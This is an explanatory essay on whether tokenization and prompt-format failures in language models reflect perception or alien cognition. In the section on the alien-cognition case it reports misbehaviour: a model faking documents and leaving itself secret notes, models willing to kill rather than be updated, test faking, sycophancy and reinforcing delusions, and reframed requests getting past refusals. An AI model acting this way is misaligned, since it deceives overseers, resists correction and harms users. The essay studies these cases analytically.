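# Whether tokenization and formatting failures count against language models sharing human concepts and values

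## How text reaches a language model and which failures are in question

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of human writing to predict what comes next in a text. In 2024, many of them could write a competent page on growing strawberries and still miscount the r's in "strawberry". On the perceptual view, this mistake comes from how the model takes in text, and the model still has concepts, perhaps including moral ones, that resemble a human's. On the alien-cognition view, the mistake reveals thinking and motivation unlike a human's, which fluent prose usually hides.

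The strawberry question spread through social media and technology forums around the middle of 2024, according to Cambridge Mathematics' *Can AI really do maths or is it just guessing cleverly*. Yank-Jacobs (2026) recalls in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* that most models of that generation miscounted letters about half the time. Newer models usually get "strawberry" right, but this is weaker evidence of progress than it seems because the web they learn from is now full of the answer. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple how many Rs* reported that users could still get ChatGPT to miscount by switching to "cranberry". As late as September 2026, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) described a viral video in which ChatGPT miscounts the e's in a word and then defends its answer.

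### From letters to token numbers

A language model computes with numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first converts text into numbers. It cuts the text into tokens, often words or parts of words, drawn from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each token has a number, and the model receives those numbers instead of letters. A fixed list can't include every word because new ones keep appearing, and splitting text into single characters would make every text very long. The usual compromise is byte-pair encoding, a data-compression technique from 1994. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it so that a translation system with a fixed vocabulary could handle rare words.

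The algorithm starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbours in a sample of text, fuses the commonest pair into a new token, and counts again. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, run it on six words: "set new new renew reset renew". The vocabulary begins as six letters and the space, written ␣ below, which sticks to the front of the word that follows it. The pair n + e occurs four times, twice in the two copies of "new" and twice in the two copies of "renew". (The pair e + w also occurs four times; the textbook breaks the tie in favour of n + e.) Here are the first six merges and what they do to "renew":

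| Merge | Pair fused | Count | "␣renew" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n + e | 4 | ␣ · r · e · ne · w |
| 2 | ne + w | 4 | ␣ · r · e · new |
| 3 | ␣ + r | 3 | ␣r · e · new |
| 4 | ␣r + e | 3 | ␣re · new |
| 5 | ␣ + new | 2 | ␣re · new |
| 6 | ␣re + new | 2 | ␣renew |

The tokens can be numbered in the order they joined the vocabulary, with the space as 1 and e, n, r, s, t and w as 2 to 7. "␣renew" is then a single token, number 13. The word "newer" never occurred in the sample, but the same merges, applied in the same order, split "␣newer" into ␣new, e and r, so the model receives 12, 2, 4. The second e in "newer" has its own number, but the first is part of token 12, and nothing about the number 12 indicates which letters the token contains. A model can still learn this from training text, such as passages that spell words out, but it cannot get it by inspecting its input.

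Real tokenizers do the same thing with tens of thousands of merges, which gives vocabularies of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most English words become single tokens, but the splits can be inconsistent. Jurafsky and Martin show that the tokenizer of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, splits "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence into "Any" and "how" but keeps lower-case "anyhow" whole when it follows a space. It also splits a 16-word Spanish recipe sentence into 33 tokens, but the 14-word English translation into only 18. Some models read text byte by byte (roughly letter by letter), but LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in October 2026 that most language models still don't receive the letters directly.

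A given tokenizer always splits the same text in the same way, and that split is the text's canonical tokenization. The vocabulary also allows other ways to split the same text. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "␣cat", which could be given to a model as one token, as two (␣ and cat), or as three (␣, c and at). Ordinary training uses only the canonical tokenization.

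### From token numbers to an answer

Inside the model, each token number selects a row from a large table. The row is a list of numbers, the token's embedding vector, with 512 entries in the original version of the transformer, the design that nearly all current models share. In the textbook's illustration, "thanks for all the" becomes 5, 4000, 10532, 2224, and the model fetches those four rows. In the simplest design it then adds a second vector that marks the position in the text:

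$$x_i = E[w_i] + P[i]$$

where $w_i$ is the number of the $i$-th token, $E$ the table of embeddings and $P$ the table of positions. The token numbers themselves are arbitrary labels. That 12 and 13 are neighbours in the toy vocabulary means nothing, and if a model treats "new" and "renew" as related, it does so because training has shaped their vectors accordingly.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from a dozen to 96 or more. At each layer, a mechanism called attention adds to each token's vector a weighted sum of information from that token and the ones before it, and a small network then transforms the result. A token's hidden state is the list of numbers that represents it at a given layer. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". The embedding of "it" is the same in every sentence, but a few layers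 up, its hidden state can include information from both "chicken" and "road". The pronoun could still refer to either, since the word that settles the question, "tired", comes later. In the lower layers the hidden state mostly represents the current token, while near the top it usually represents the next one.

To produce output, the model compares the last token's final hidden state, $h_N$, with the vector of every token in the vocabulary. That yields one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

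$$u = h_N E^{\top}, \qquad y_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. When someone asks the model to count letters in "strawberry", the program picks the number in its answer in the same way. The word's ten letters are never laid out separately for counting unless the model first writes them out.

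The two views differ over what the middle of the path contains. In this report, "conceptual core" means internal representations of meaning, including moral meaning, that a model uses regardless of the input's form. The perceptual view is right only if such a core exists and is humanlike. An alien-cognition theorist can deny either that such a core exists or that it is humanlike.

### What formatting is for a model

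A language model receives colons, tabs and line breaks in the same sequence of token numbers as the words and processes them through the same layers, whereas a human reader mostly ignores layout. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) tests small changes in layout. It presents worked examples as "Sentence:" followed by a text and "Label:" followed by a number, then replaces the colon with a space or a tab, or puts both fields on one line. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) used a grammar to generate formats that all meant the same to a human reader, although few people would choose some of them, such as those with a double colon as separator. Formatting here also includes the labels on multiple-choice options (A to D, or 1 to 4) and the order of the parts, such as whether the instructions come before or after the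 passage they apply to.

Chatbots add another layer of formatting, a chat template that wraps the conversation in special tokens marking which part is the system's standing instructions, which is the user's message and which is the assistant's reply. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tests models with and without this template. Templates differ between models. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists the templates of five models, some built from special markers and one from little more than the plain words "User" and "Assistant", and warns that a malformed prompt can corrupt the model's output. A template may also add words. According to *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the tokenizer for the Dream models inserts a line saying the model is a helpful assistant, while the one for the LLaDA models does not,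 so the same question reaches the two families as different text.

Developers can partly control how much a model depends on such conventions. The *K2-Horizon* (2026) family of open models was trained on nine combinations of formats for describing and calling software tools, so that the models would learn what a tool is for rather than one particular syntax.

### Which failures count

An input-level quirk is a failure or change of answer that depends on how text is encoded or laid out rather than on its meaning. The dispute concerns three kinds.

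Some failures involve spelling and counting, such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues, 2025) attributes these failures to tokenization and uses the term "perceptual gaps", which already suggests that the problem lies in perception rather than in the model's concepts.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) defines glitch tokens as tokens that are in the vocabulary but appeared rarely or never in the model's training data. In *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found a batch of them while mapping the embeddings of older GPT models, and asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each one. It answered " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute" and "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk." OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT within weeks, but these replies are still the examples most often quoted to argue that language models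 have alien minds, because no human who fails to make out a word responds like that.

Sensitivity to layout gets less attention from the public and probably matters more in practice. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, gave models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, each preceded by a few solved examples. They changed only the character separating the examples, trying thirty in all. Between the best character and the worst, accuracy fell by 18.3 points for a small Llama model, 23.5 for a Qwen model and 29.4 for a Gemma model. They could put any of the three at the top of the ranking by choosing the character. Size did not reduce the sensitivity. On a test of common sense, accuracy varied by 29 points for the small Llama model and by 40 points for one nearly nine times larger.

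GPT-4o did worse still, scoring 78.6% when "@" separated the examples and 33.0% when "?" did. But its average over all the characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8, which implies that the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. GPT-4o was fairly steady across most separators and did far worse with at least one. No human test-taker would fail this way, but it is a different failure from giving answers that change with every separator.

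Changes of wording that alter a prompt's meaning or social cues do not count as input-level quirks. Su and colleagues use "prompt sensitivity" broadly enough to cover the difference between "Tell me" and "Please describe", but a person might well answer those two requests differently, and a model that does so is, if anything, behaving like a human. Telling the model that the user is a doctor, or giving it a persona to play, does not count either. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since a question mark between two examples carries a little meaning and capital letters can read as shouting. In chat templates, the form of a marker is a matter of layout, so two models may mark the user's turn with different tokens. The marker's function does affect meaning, because moving a sentence from the user's turn into the system instructions changes who is speaking and with what authority.

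### Concepts, value concepts and governing values

Arguments about these quirks tend to conflate three claims, though some could be true and others false. The first is that a model has humanlike concepts, meaning that its hidden states group and separate things roughly as people do. Strawberries would belong with raspberries and jam, whatever form the word takes when it reaches the model. The second, more specific claim is that the model has humanlike value concepts. It represents concepts such as cruelty, fairness or consent in a way that sorts new cases as people would, including cases unlike any in its training text. The third claim, which matters most for safety, is that those value concepts govern what the model does. When it chooses between two actions, its representation of cruelty must weigh against the cruel one strongly enough to decide the choice.

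A person or model can have other concepts but lack the concept of a particular value, or have that concept and not act on it. For example, a con artist needs to understand honesty well to deceive people, and a scholar of a dead religion can know exactly which foods it forbade and still eat them.

The quirks therefore bear on the three claims unequally. A miscounted letter could count only against the claim about humanlike concepts, and only weakly, since many people who cannot spell "rhubarb" know what rhubarb is. A moral verdict that flips when a tab replaces a colon is a bigger problem for the claim about value concepts, though the flip alone does not show whether the representation changed or only how the model got from it to the answer. And a model whose verdicts were sound in every format could still act against them, so sound verdicts would not establish that its value concepts govern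 its behavior.

This last gap is why the dispute bears on alignment by default, the hypothesis that ordinary training on human data yields systems with acceptable values. The hypothesis allows for routine effort by developers but denies that anyone must first solve some deep problem about how to give a machine values. It requires that the values govern the system's behavior, so a model that understood human morality perfectly but was guided by something else would count against it.

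## The case that these failures are perceptual

People usually argue for the perceptual view in pieces, in reply to whichever failure is going round at the time. No single source states the whole argument, but it is easy enough to assemble:

1. A language model never receives the letters of a word.
2. Its failures at spelling, rhyming and counting letters are the ones that missing letters would produce.
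3. The failures shrink when someone supplies the letters.
4. Tasks that turn on what words mean do not suffer in the same way.
5. So the failures are weak evidence about whether the model's concepts are humanlike.

Hardly anyone disputes the first claim. The next three come mostly from people who experimented with OpenAI's early models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The conclusion also requires an account of when a failure counts against an ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) offer a well-developed one in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, though they did not write it with tokenizers in mind.

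### What a model without letters gets wrong

By 2019, before the strawberry question, experiments with GPT-2 had raised the suspicion that its byte-pair encoding was harming its arithmetic and its verse, which hardly ever rhymed. GPT-2 was bad at so many other tasks that these failures were weak evidence. GPT-3, released in 2020 and 116 times larger, was a better test. It wrote good parodies and could explain what a pun was, but its own puns, rhymes, anagrams and arithmetic had improved much less than the rest of its writing. A general lack of ability would not explain why those tasks in particular lagged. People do all of them by attending to the letters, sounds or digits inside a word or number, which tokens hide.

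GPT-3 received the "2020" in "2020 + 1" as one token, but the correct answer consisted of two, "20" and "21". The tokenizer split other numbers in different places, so the model had to learn addition from inconsistently divided numbers. Developers later used tokens with a fixed number of digits, and arithmetic improved, although much else about the models changed in the same years.

Users also tried supplying what was missing. GPT-3 got better at anagrams when they put a space between the letters, which forces one token per letter, and the same trick helped with puzzles such as "abc is to abcd as ijk is to what?" Its arithmetic improved several-fold when the numbers had commas in them, since no piece could then be longer than three digits. (The commas may also have helped in another way, by making the prompt resemble the kind of text in which people write out sums with care.)

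GPT-3 still could not rhyme reliably when users spaced out the letters or even wrote words in the phonetic alphabet, which it knew fairly well. Defenders of the perceptual view argue that if the training text hid the sounds of words, no prompt can restore them afterwards. This may well be right, but it means the view can explain success with spaced letters by saying that the model had lacked the letters, and failure by saying that it had lacked them for too long. To settle the question, researchers would have to train models that differ only in how they receive text.

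In 2025 people argued again about whether a language model can count the r's in "strawberry". GPT-4o receives the word, when it follows a space, as token number 101830. One side held that the model can therefore answer only from memory. The other side replied that someone who hears the question can't see the letters either, but can recall the spelling and count. GPT-3.5, an older model, could do this too when a user told it to write the letters one per line and keep a running tally of the r's. It reached the correct total of 3, although it wrote the tally for the first r next to the a.

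This reply partly supports the perceptual view, since it shows that the model had the knowledge it needed. But if GPT-3.5 could spell the word and could count, the lack of letters in its input explains why the task was harder than it looks, not why the model answered without spelling the word out first. A person in the same position usually knows to do that. Part of the failure was therefore the model's poor grasp of its own limits, which has little to do with input.

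One proposed remedy was a "zoom" tool that a model could call to get a word back as separate letters. One objection was that receiving letters on request is not the same as having trained on them, just as a person born blind does not have normal sight the day after an operation. Another was that zooming in does not help with properties that depend on the whole word or picture, such as whether two words rhyme well enough for a poem, or whether a tree in a Pokémon game is the kind that a player can cut down. Supporters of the tool answered that letters never determined rhyme anyway, since "bead" rhymes with only one of the two pronunciations of "read". That is true, but English spelling follows sound closely enough for a reader to get most rhymes right.

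The 2020 contrast between satire and puns gives some support to the claim that the damage does not extend to tasks that depend on meaning, and so does an example with images. Claude, Anthropic's model, failed a visual puzzle about patterns in a grid when it received screenshots, but solved the same puzzle when a user typed out the grid with one token per cell. This was only one puzzle, but it is the right kind of evidence because the form of the input changed while the required reasoning stayed the same.

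### When a failure counts against an ability

Even if a model fails a task because it lacks access to letters, it still has to be shown why this failure doesn't count against its concepts. Millière and Rathkopf start from cognitive scientists' distinction between performance and competence. They define performance as how closely a system's behavior matches a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a nervous student may perform badly despite being competent. Researchers readily warn that a language model's good score may not reflect real ability, but they seldom apply the same caution to a bad score. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of treating every failure as a lack of competence when some auxiliary factor may have caused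 it.

One example is an experiment by Hu and Frank on grammar. To find out whether a model can tell "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied", a researcher can ask it which sentence is better, or check which sentence it assigns the higher probability. Models often do better by the second method, so the question also tests their ability to make explicit judgements about grammar.

Millière and Rathkopf treat counting as an auxiliary demand, one separate from the ability being tested. Lewis and Mitchell found that models got worse at analogies between strings of letters when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly without a tool. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the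 alphabet on the page. Millière and Rathkopf classify a demand as auxiliary by the cause of the failure. If the failure comes from parts of the system that don't contribute to its successes in normal circumstances, the competence may be intact.

Asking how many r's are in "strawberry" is a fair test of spelling, and a model that answers "two" has failed it. But if the question is meant to test whether the model has the concept of a strawberry, the need to know the spelling is an auxiliary demand. This is enough for the perceptual argument, provided that the part of the model that handles spelling contributes nothing to its understanding of fruit.

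*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists tokenization and prompt format among the auxiliary factors, though Millière and Rathkopf do not include tokenization in their list. Its example is a false-belief test, which checks whether the test-taker expects people to act on their false beliefs. A model without chatbot training may be unable to answer in the required format but still assign the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

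The argument from missing letters does not cover prompt format. When GPT-4o's score collapsed because a question mark separated the examples, nothing was missing from its input. Defenders of the perceptual view have to argue instead that the question mark interfered with the model's use of knowledge it still had. Millière and Rathkopf describe interference of this kind in small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock), where a general method can already exist while memorized answers still get in its way. But a mind whose knowledge is so easily disturbed has a different problem from one that can't see the page, and the comparison with eyesight makes the model look better than it should.

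The framework is also open to abuse, because a determined defender of language models can call any embarrassing failure auxiliary and stretch "ideal conditions" to mean whatever conditions the model does well in. Millière and Rathkopf's safeguard is to look inside the model and check whether the supposed auxiliary factor caused the failure. They also defend a narrower claim than the perceptual view. If a model adds numbers by a reliable general method that no human uses, they count it as competent at addition and regard it as chauvinism to say otherwise. An alien-cognition theorist could agree. Millière and Rathkopf's argument can show that a spelling mistake doesn't reflect a lack of competence, but it doesn't settle whether the model's competence rests on humanlike concepts.

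### What people born blind know about colour

Defenders of the perceptual view can draw an analogy with blindness. Research at Johns Hopkins University, described by the National Eye Institute (2021), found that people born blind were less likely than sighted people to know that bananas are yellow. But they understood equally well that two bananas are probably the same colour, and why, and that two cars may well differ. They also made the same inferences as sighted people about kinds of object that were new to both groups. These findings are nearly the opposite of what John Locke's view would suggest, since he thought no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. The cognitive neuroscientist Marina Bedny, whose team did the research, describes the intuition that comes from Locke as the idea that a blind person could learn the arbitrary fact that marigolds are yellow but would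 miss any deeper understanding.

If models are like this, miscounting the r's in a word is like not knowing that bananas are yellow, because the model is missing a surface fact but otherwise understands what is going on.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory shows a limit of the analogy. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked blind and sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but at only 0.35 for colour. This is surprising because sighted people found colour the easiest of the three to put into words, so anyone who learned from descriptions should have learned it best. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. For example,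 a bat is a mammal, so it probably has fur. This method fails for colour, which follows kind much less closely.

As with colour, a model can't work out spelling from its other knowledge, since knowing that a strawberry is a fruit doesn't reveal how many r's the word has. A model could therefore spell poorly even if its other knowledge was good, as the perceptual view requires. Blind people and models can also guess in similar ways. The blind group's colour piles correlated weakly with how closely the animals were related (0.21), while the sighted group's did not (0.03), which suggests that blind participants guessed from the kind of animal when they had nothing better to use. When asked to spell "riedenheit", which it received as a single token, ChatGPT gave the letters of "Zufriedenheit", the German word that contains it.

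*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* takes a more cautious view of the same literature. In Kim and colleagues' study, both blind and sighted participants knew that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but did not use colour when sorting them into groups, so this knowledge played little part in how they organized the concepts. If the same can happen in a model, its ability to recite a moral distinction is weaker evidence of how it sorts cases than one might hope.

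The analogy to blindness has a more basic weakness. People born blind share almost everything else with the sighted, including hands, hunger, parents and a brain with the same evolutionary history, while a model trained only on text has none of these. Any of them might be what keeps blind people's concepts close to everyone else's.

### Whether perception and thought come apart

The analogy depends on a view of the mind in which perception supplies material and thought then works on it separately. The philosopher Jerry Fodor set out a classic version of this view in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). In his account, the systems that handle input are fast and automatic, and they cannot draw on most of what a person believes. For example, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Central thought, by contrast, can draw on anything the person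 knows.

A tokenizer fits Fodor's description better than any human sense does. It runs automatically, and nothing the model has learned can change how it splits text. But tokenization is only the first step, and there is no obvious point in the model's layers where perception ends and thinking begins.

Some critics dispute Fodor's boundary even for people. Paul Churchland argued that long training changes perception itself, so that a musician comes to hear structure in a chord that others miss. Other critics hold that concepts are partly made of sensory material. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* traces this idea to Aristotle, who thought it impossible to think without mental images, and notes that people born blind are an apparent counterexample. Brain imaging gives some support to separating concepts from perception. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges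 in the absence of vision*, participants made fine distinctions between spoken words such as "flash" and "sparkle", and the researchers found no evidence that sighted people represented these meanings in visual areas. They argue that abstract networks hold such concepts and that blindness leaves those networks intact. Colour again fits less well, since some earlier studies found responses to colour words in the visual areas of sighted people but not of blind people.

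In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues had two OpenAI models and two Google models rate about 4,400 words on scales that thousands of people had already used. Some scales measured how pleasant or exciting a word was, and others how much people experience what it refers to through a particular sense or part of the body, such as smell or the torso. The models kept replying that they had no body, so Xu and colleagues asked about human experience instead. The researchers checked whether a model's ratings agreed with a person's about as well as two people's ratings agree with each other.

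| Kind of feature | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not sensory or motor | 16 of 28 comparisons | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

*Comparisons with no credible evidence that a model agreed with people less than they agreed with each other.*

The results broadly match what the perceptual view predicts. Models did worst on the features that depend on channels they lack. They did well on valence, meaning how good or bad a thing seems. The average valence ratings from GPT-3.5, a model trained only on text, correlated with people's at 0.90. Valence is the closest thing in the study to a value concept, but it isn't very close, since a rater could score both "mercy" and "birthday" high without knowing that only mercy bears on how to treat an enemy.

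The same numbers could also mean that a model has a somewhat different concept of a flower, rather than the human concept with a label missing, because the smell is arguably part of what people mean by a flower. Xu and colleagues lean toward this reading and suggest that models need sensory input to close the gap. GPT-4, which was trained on images, had its largest advantage over GPT-3.5 on features related to vision. But the two models differed in many other ways, and DeepSeek-V3, which takes only text, performed about as well as GPT-4. Better learning from text may therefore explain some of the improvement that the researchers credit to images. They collected most of the ratings from 2023 models, so the exact counts are probably out of date. Ratings are also outputs, and two systems with quite different hidden states can give similar ratings.

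### One training process for reading and meaning

The most serious objection to the perceptual view concerns its own distinction between perception and concepts. A person's eyes largely develop before she has the concept of a strawberry, and a cataract can later cloud them without changing that concept. In a language model, only the tokenizer is developed separately. Everything after it, from the embedding table to the last layer, is trained together to predict the next token, without anyone designing separate parts for reading and understanding.

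Cosma and colleagues, who themselves describe the failures as perceptual gaps, supply the best evidence for this objection. They used 19 artificial tasks to isolate work with characters and followed how the ability developed. It emerged suddenly, late in training. Models of percolation, the process by which scattered links join into one connected network once there are enough of them, fit this pattern. They conclude that learning which characters make up a word is "not fundamentally different from learning commonsense knowledge".

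If so, a model learns that "strawberry" has three r's much as it learns that strawberries bruise easily, and the miscount looks more like a gap in knowledge than a failure of perception. Similar gaps could exist beyond spelling. People rarely write out the letters of a common word because every reader can see them, and they rarely state the most basic moral distinctions because every reader already makes them. A model might therefore be slow to learn both.

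The defender can answer that Cosma and colleagues also found that a small change to the model's architecture greatly improved its work with characters while keeping the advantages of tokens. If so, the problem was probably local. But a small change could also fix the problem in a system where reading and meaning are thoroughly entangled, so the repair doesn't show that they are separate. Training may still have separated them, with early layers identifying each word and later layers handling its meaning in the same way however it was tokenized. Finding out requires examining the model's hidden states, since an analogy with human eyesight can't settle it.

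## The case that these failures reveal alien cognition

A miscounted letter can support the alien-cognition view even if the error itself is unimportant. The view's defenders think a chatbot's everyday behavior reveals little about what produces it, because developers train it to sound like a pleasant person, so they look for moments when it stops sounding like one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book arguing that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

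### Why edge cases carry the argument

In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of those resources, Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI that deeply wants to be helpful with one whose stranger drives happen to produce helpful behavior under typical conditions, though it would like some other conditions even more. Both behave well in ordinary conversations, so the evidence to distinguish them has to come from strange or high-pressure situations. Yudkowsky and Soares cite human evolution as a precedent. Prehistoric people were good at passing on their genes, and it became obvious that humans wanted other things only after birth control was invented.

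They then list six worrying cases. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 faked legal documents and left itself secret notes. In Anthropic's hypothetical scenario, nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person rather than undergo an update. Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked tests on difficult coding tasks, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update, and several chatbots reinforced their users' delusions.

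Yudkowsky and Soares add examples of what they call "strikingly inhuman psychologies". Models left to talk to each other drift into gibberish. GPT-5 writes bad prose that other models find delightful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing Minecraft, kept walling players into a small box to protect them from threats. They also cite SolidGoldMagikarp and AIs that failed to understand sentences without punctuation, treating these input-level quirks as the same sort of evidence as the walled-in players.

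Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a similar point in 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release. He described it as an alien that training had forced into a roughly human shape, and wrote that the alien shows as soon as someone scratches the surface. His evidence was that users could disguise or reframe a request that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse, and it would comply. A person who objects to helping a burglar doesn't usually drop the objection because the burglar words the request differently. But OpenAI had added the refusals in a late and comparatively short phase of training, so the tricks may show only that this phase taught ChatGPT to recognize certain kinds of request. They don't reveal what it had learned about harm from the rest of its training data.

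Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that all six worrying cases are human behavior. They point out that Hitler was a real person and an antisemite, and that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. They argue that a theory of "human drives" therefore fits the list better than one of alien drives. They add that such behavior is rare, and that inputs chosen to make a model fail are a poor guide to how future systems will act.

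This is a good reply to the six cases, but it doesn't cover the gibberish, the Minecraft boxes or SolidGoldMagikarp. It also doesn't refute the alien-drives theory, since an alien system trained on a great deal of human writing would also have learned how blackmail works. If Barnett and colleagues are right, the input-level quirks become more important to the alien-cognition view, because they are among the few remaining examples that no human would produce. But they reveal nothing obvious about drives, since no one can identify a goal that a model is pursuing when it answers " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute".

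Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on a case about motives rather than input. When asked in the abstract, chatbots readily say that encouraging a psychotic person's delusions is harmful, but some of them do it anyway. This is an argument against the claim that a model's value concepts govern its behavior, and it assumes that the model has those concepts. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a milder explanation, that six hours into a conversation ChatGPT has trouble using knowledge it can state when asked directly. Defenders of the perceptual view give a similar explanation for failures caused by a misplaced question mark.

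### Predicting people without resembling them

In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to expect that a model trained on human writing won't turn out humanlike. They imagine an excellent actress who studies all the drunks in one bar until she can predict what each of them will say. She has to learn them as individuals, just as a language model has to predict particular words in context rather than the words of an average person. Learning to predict the drunks doesn't make her drunk. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would keep her sober, because being drunk would make her confuse one drunk with another.

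Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to a model that learns to predict people describing their psychedelic trips. If the model's own processing became distorted in a similar way, its predictions would get worse, and training would correct the distortion. People predict one another partly by letting themselves feel a little of what the other feels, but this works because they share a brain design. When training begins, a model has nothing in common with the people it predicts, so it can't predict them this way. They conclude that its humanlike behavior is a mask over something "that isn't very human-like at all".

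The analogy works partly because drunkenness makes people worse at predicting, whereas understanding cruelty or fairness makes them better at it. An actress who can predict what every drunk in the bar will do must know a great deal about drunkenness, and a model that can predict how people react to a betrayal presumably represents betrayal in some way that tracks their reactions. So the analogy is compatible with models having humanlike concepts, including concepts of value, but it counts against assuming that a model that represents people's values must act on them.

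The actress analogy also assumes that she has a life outside the bar, with wishes of her own. A neural network begins as random numbers, and training it to predict text needn't give it any wishes besides those of the characters it plays. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that recent models are also trained to solve problems and to produce answers that other models rate highly, which might create new drives. That is plausible, but those drives would come from the later training, so the analogy would no longer explain them.

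Barnett and colleagues object that this kind of suspicion could apply to anyone. If a coworker brings homemade cookies to the office, the motive could be generosity or a plot to poison everyone, and most possible goals that involve sharing cookies may not be generous. They argue that nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one. The actress analogy suggests a response. People trust a coworker partly because they know what human beings are like inside, and they have no such knowledge of a language model. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far a model's learning from human writing can justify the trust that people place in each other because their brains are alike.

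### Failures that come from the training objective

The perceptual view can explain a miscount by the letters missing from the model's input, but it less easily explains failures on tasks where the model receives all the information it needs. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for such failures by asking what problem language models had been trained to solve. Because a model spends most of its training predicting the next word of internet text, they expected it to do better when the correct answer was a likely string of words, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

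Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule. A model that looks for the most probable output, given the input, is in effect maximizing a product:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The last term is how common the output is in general. When a task has exactly one right answer, the first term should be enough to determine the output, because it is zero for every wrong answer. But a network never learns that term perfectly, so it leaves some probability on several candidates, and how common each one is then influences which the model produces. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behavior should look as if it carried out this calculation, not that it actually does.

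In one test, researchers gave GPT-4 a list of words and asked for the same words in reverse order. Some of the correct answers were ordinary sentences from a news site. To make unlikely answers, the researchers swapped in improbable words of the same length, in letters and tokens, and shuffled the result. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% when it was a shuffled one. For example, it should have produced "True, not was totally he pleased with the paintings" but put "he" before "totally", which is closer to normal English. Reversing a list of words requires no spelling, and the words matched in length, so tokenization is unlikely to explain the gap.

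McCoy and colleagues also used tasks that do involve letters, after checking that GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of a thousand single-token words. They asked it to decode messages in which every letter had been moved along the alphabet. It scored 82% when the shift was one place and 76% when it was three, but only 2% when it was two. Writers who explain such ciphers often use a shift of one, or of three because Julius Caesar did, but rarely two. A person who could undo shifts of one and three could also undo a shift of two. McCoy and colleagues accept that tokenization may make it harder for a model to use spelling, but that would make all of these ciphers harder, so it doesn't obviously explain why GPT-4 failed at a shift of two.

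These results come from GPT-4, a 2023 model. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, soon did much better. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated several of the tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). o1's accuracy on ciphers ran from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, compared with 13% and 51% for GPT-4. The newer model was far more accurate, but the gap between likely and unlikely answers had not shrunk. It also wrote more intermediate text when the right answer was unlikely. Models have improved a great deal since, and the evidence that the training objective has a lasting effect predates the ones people now use.

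Some of GPT-4's mistakes look more alien than others. It decoded a message ending "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own", and McCoy and colleagues expect that people would do the same. But few people would respond to failure as GPT-4 did in other cases. When it couldn't decode a cipher at all, it sometimes produced a famous quotation instead, such as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" soliloquy. When McCoy and colleagues asked it to rate the difficulty of fifteen questions it had just answered wrongly, from 1 (easiest) to 10, it gave every one a 1.

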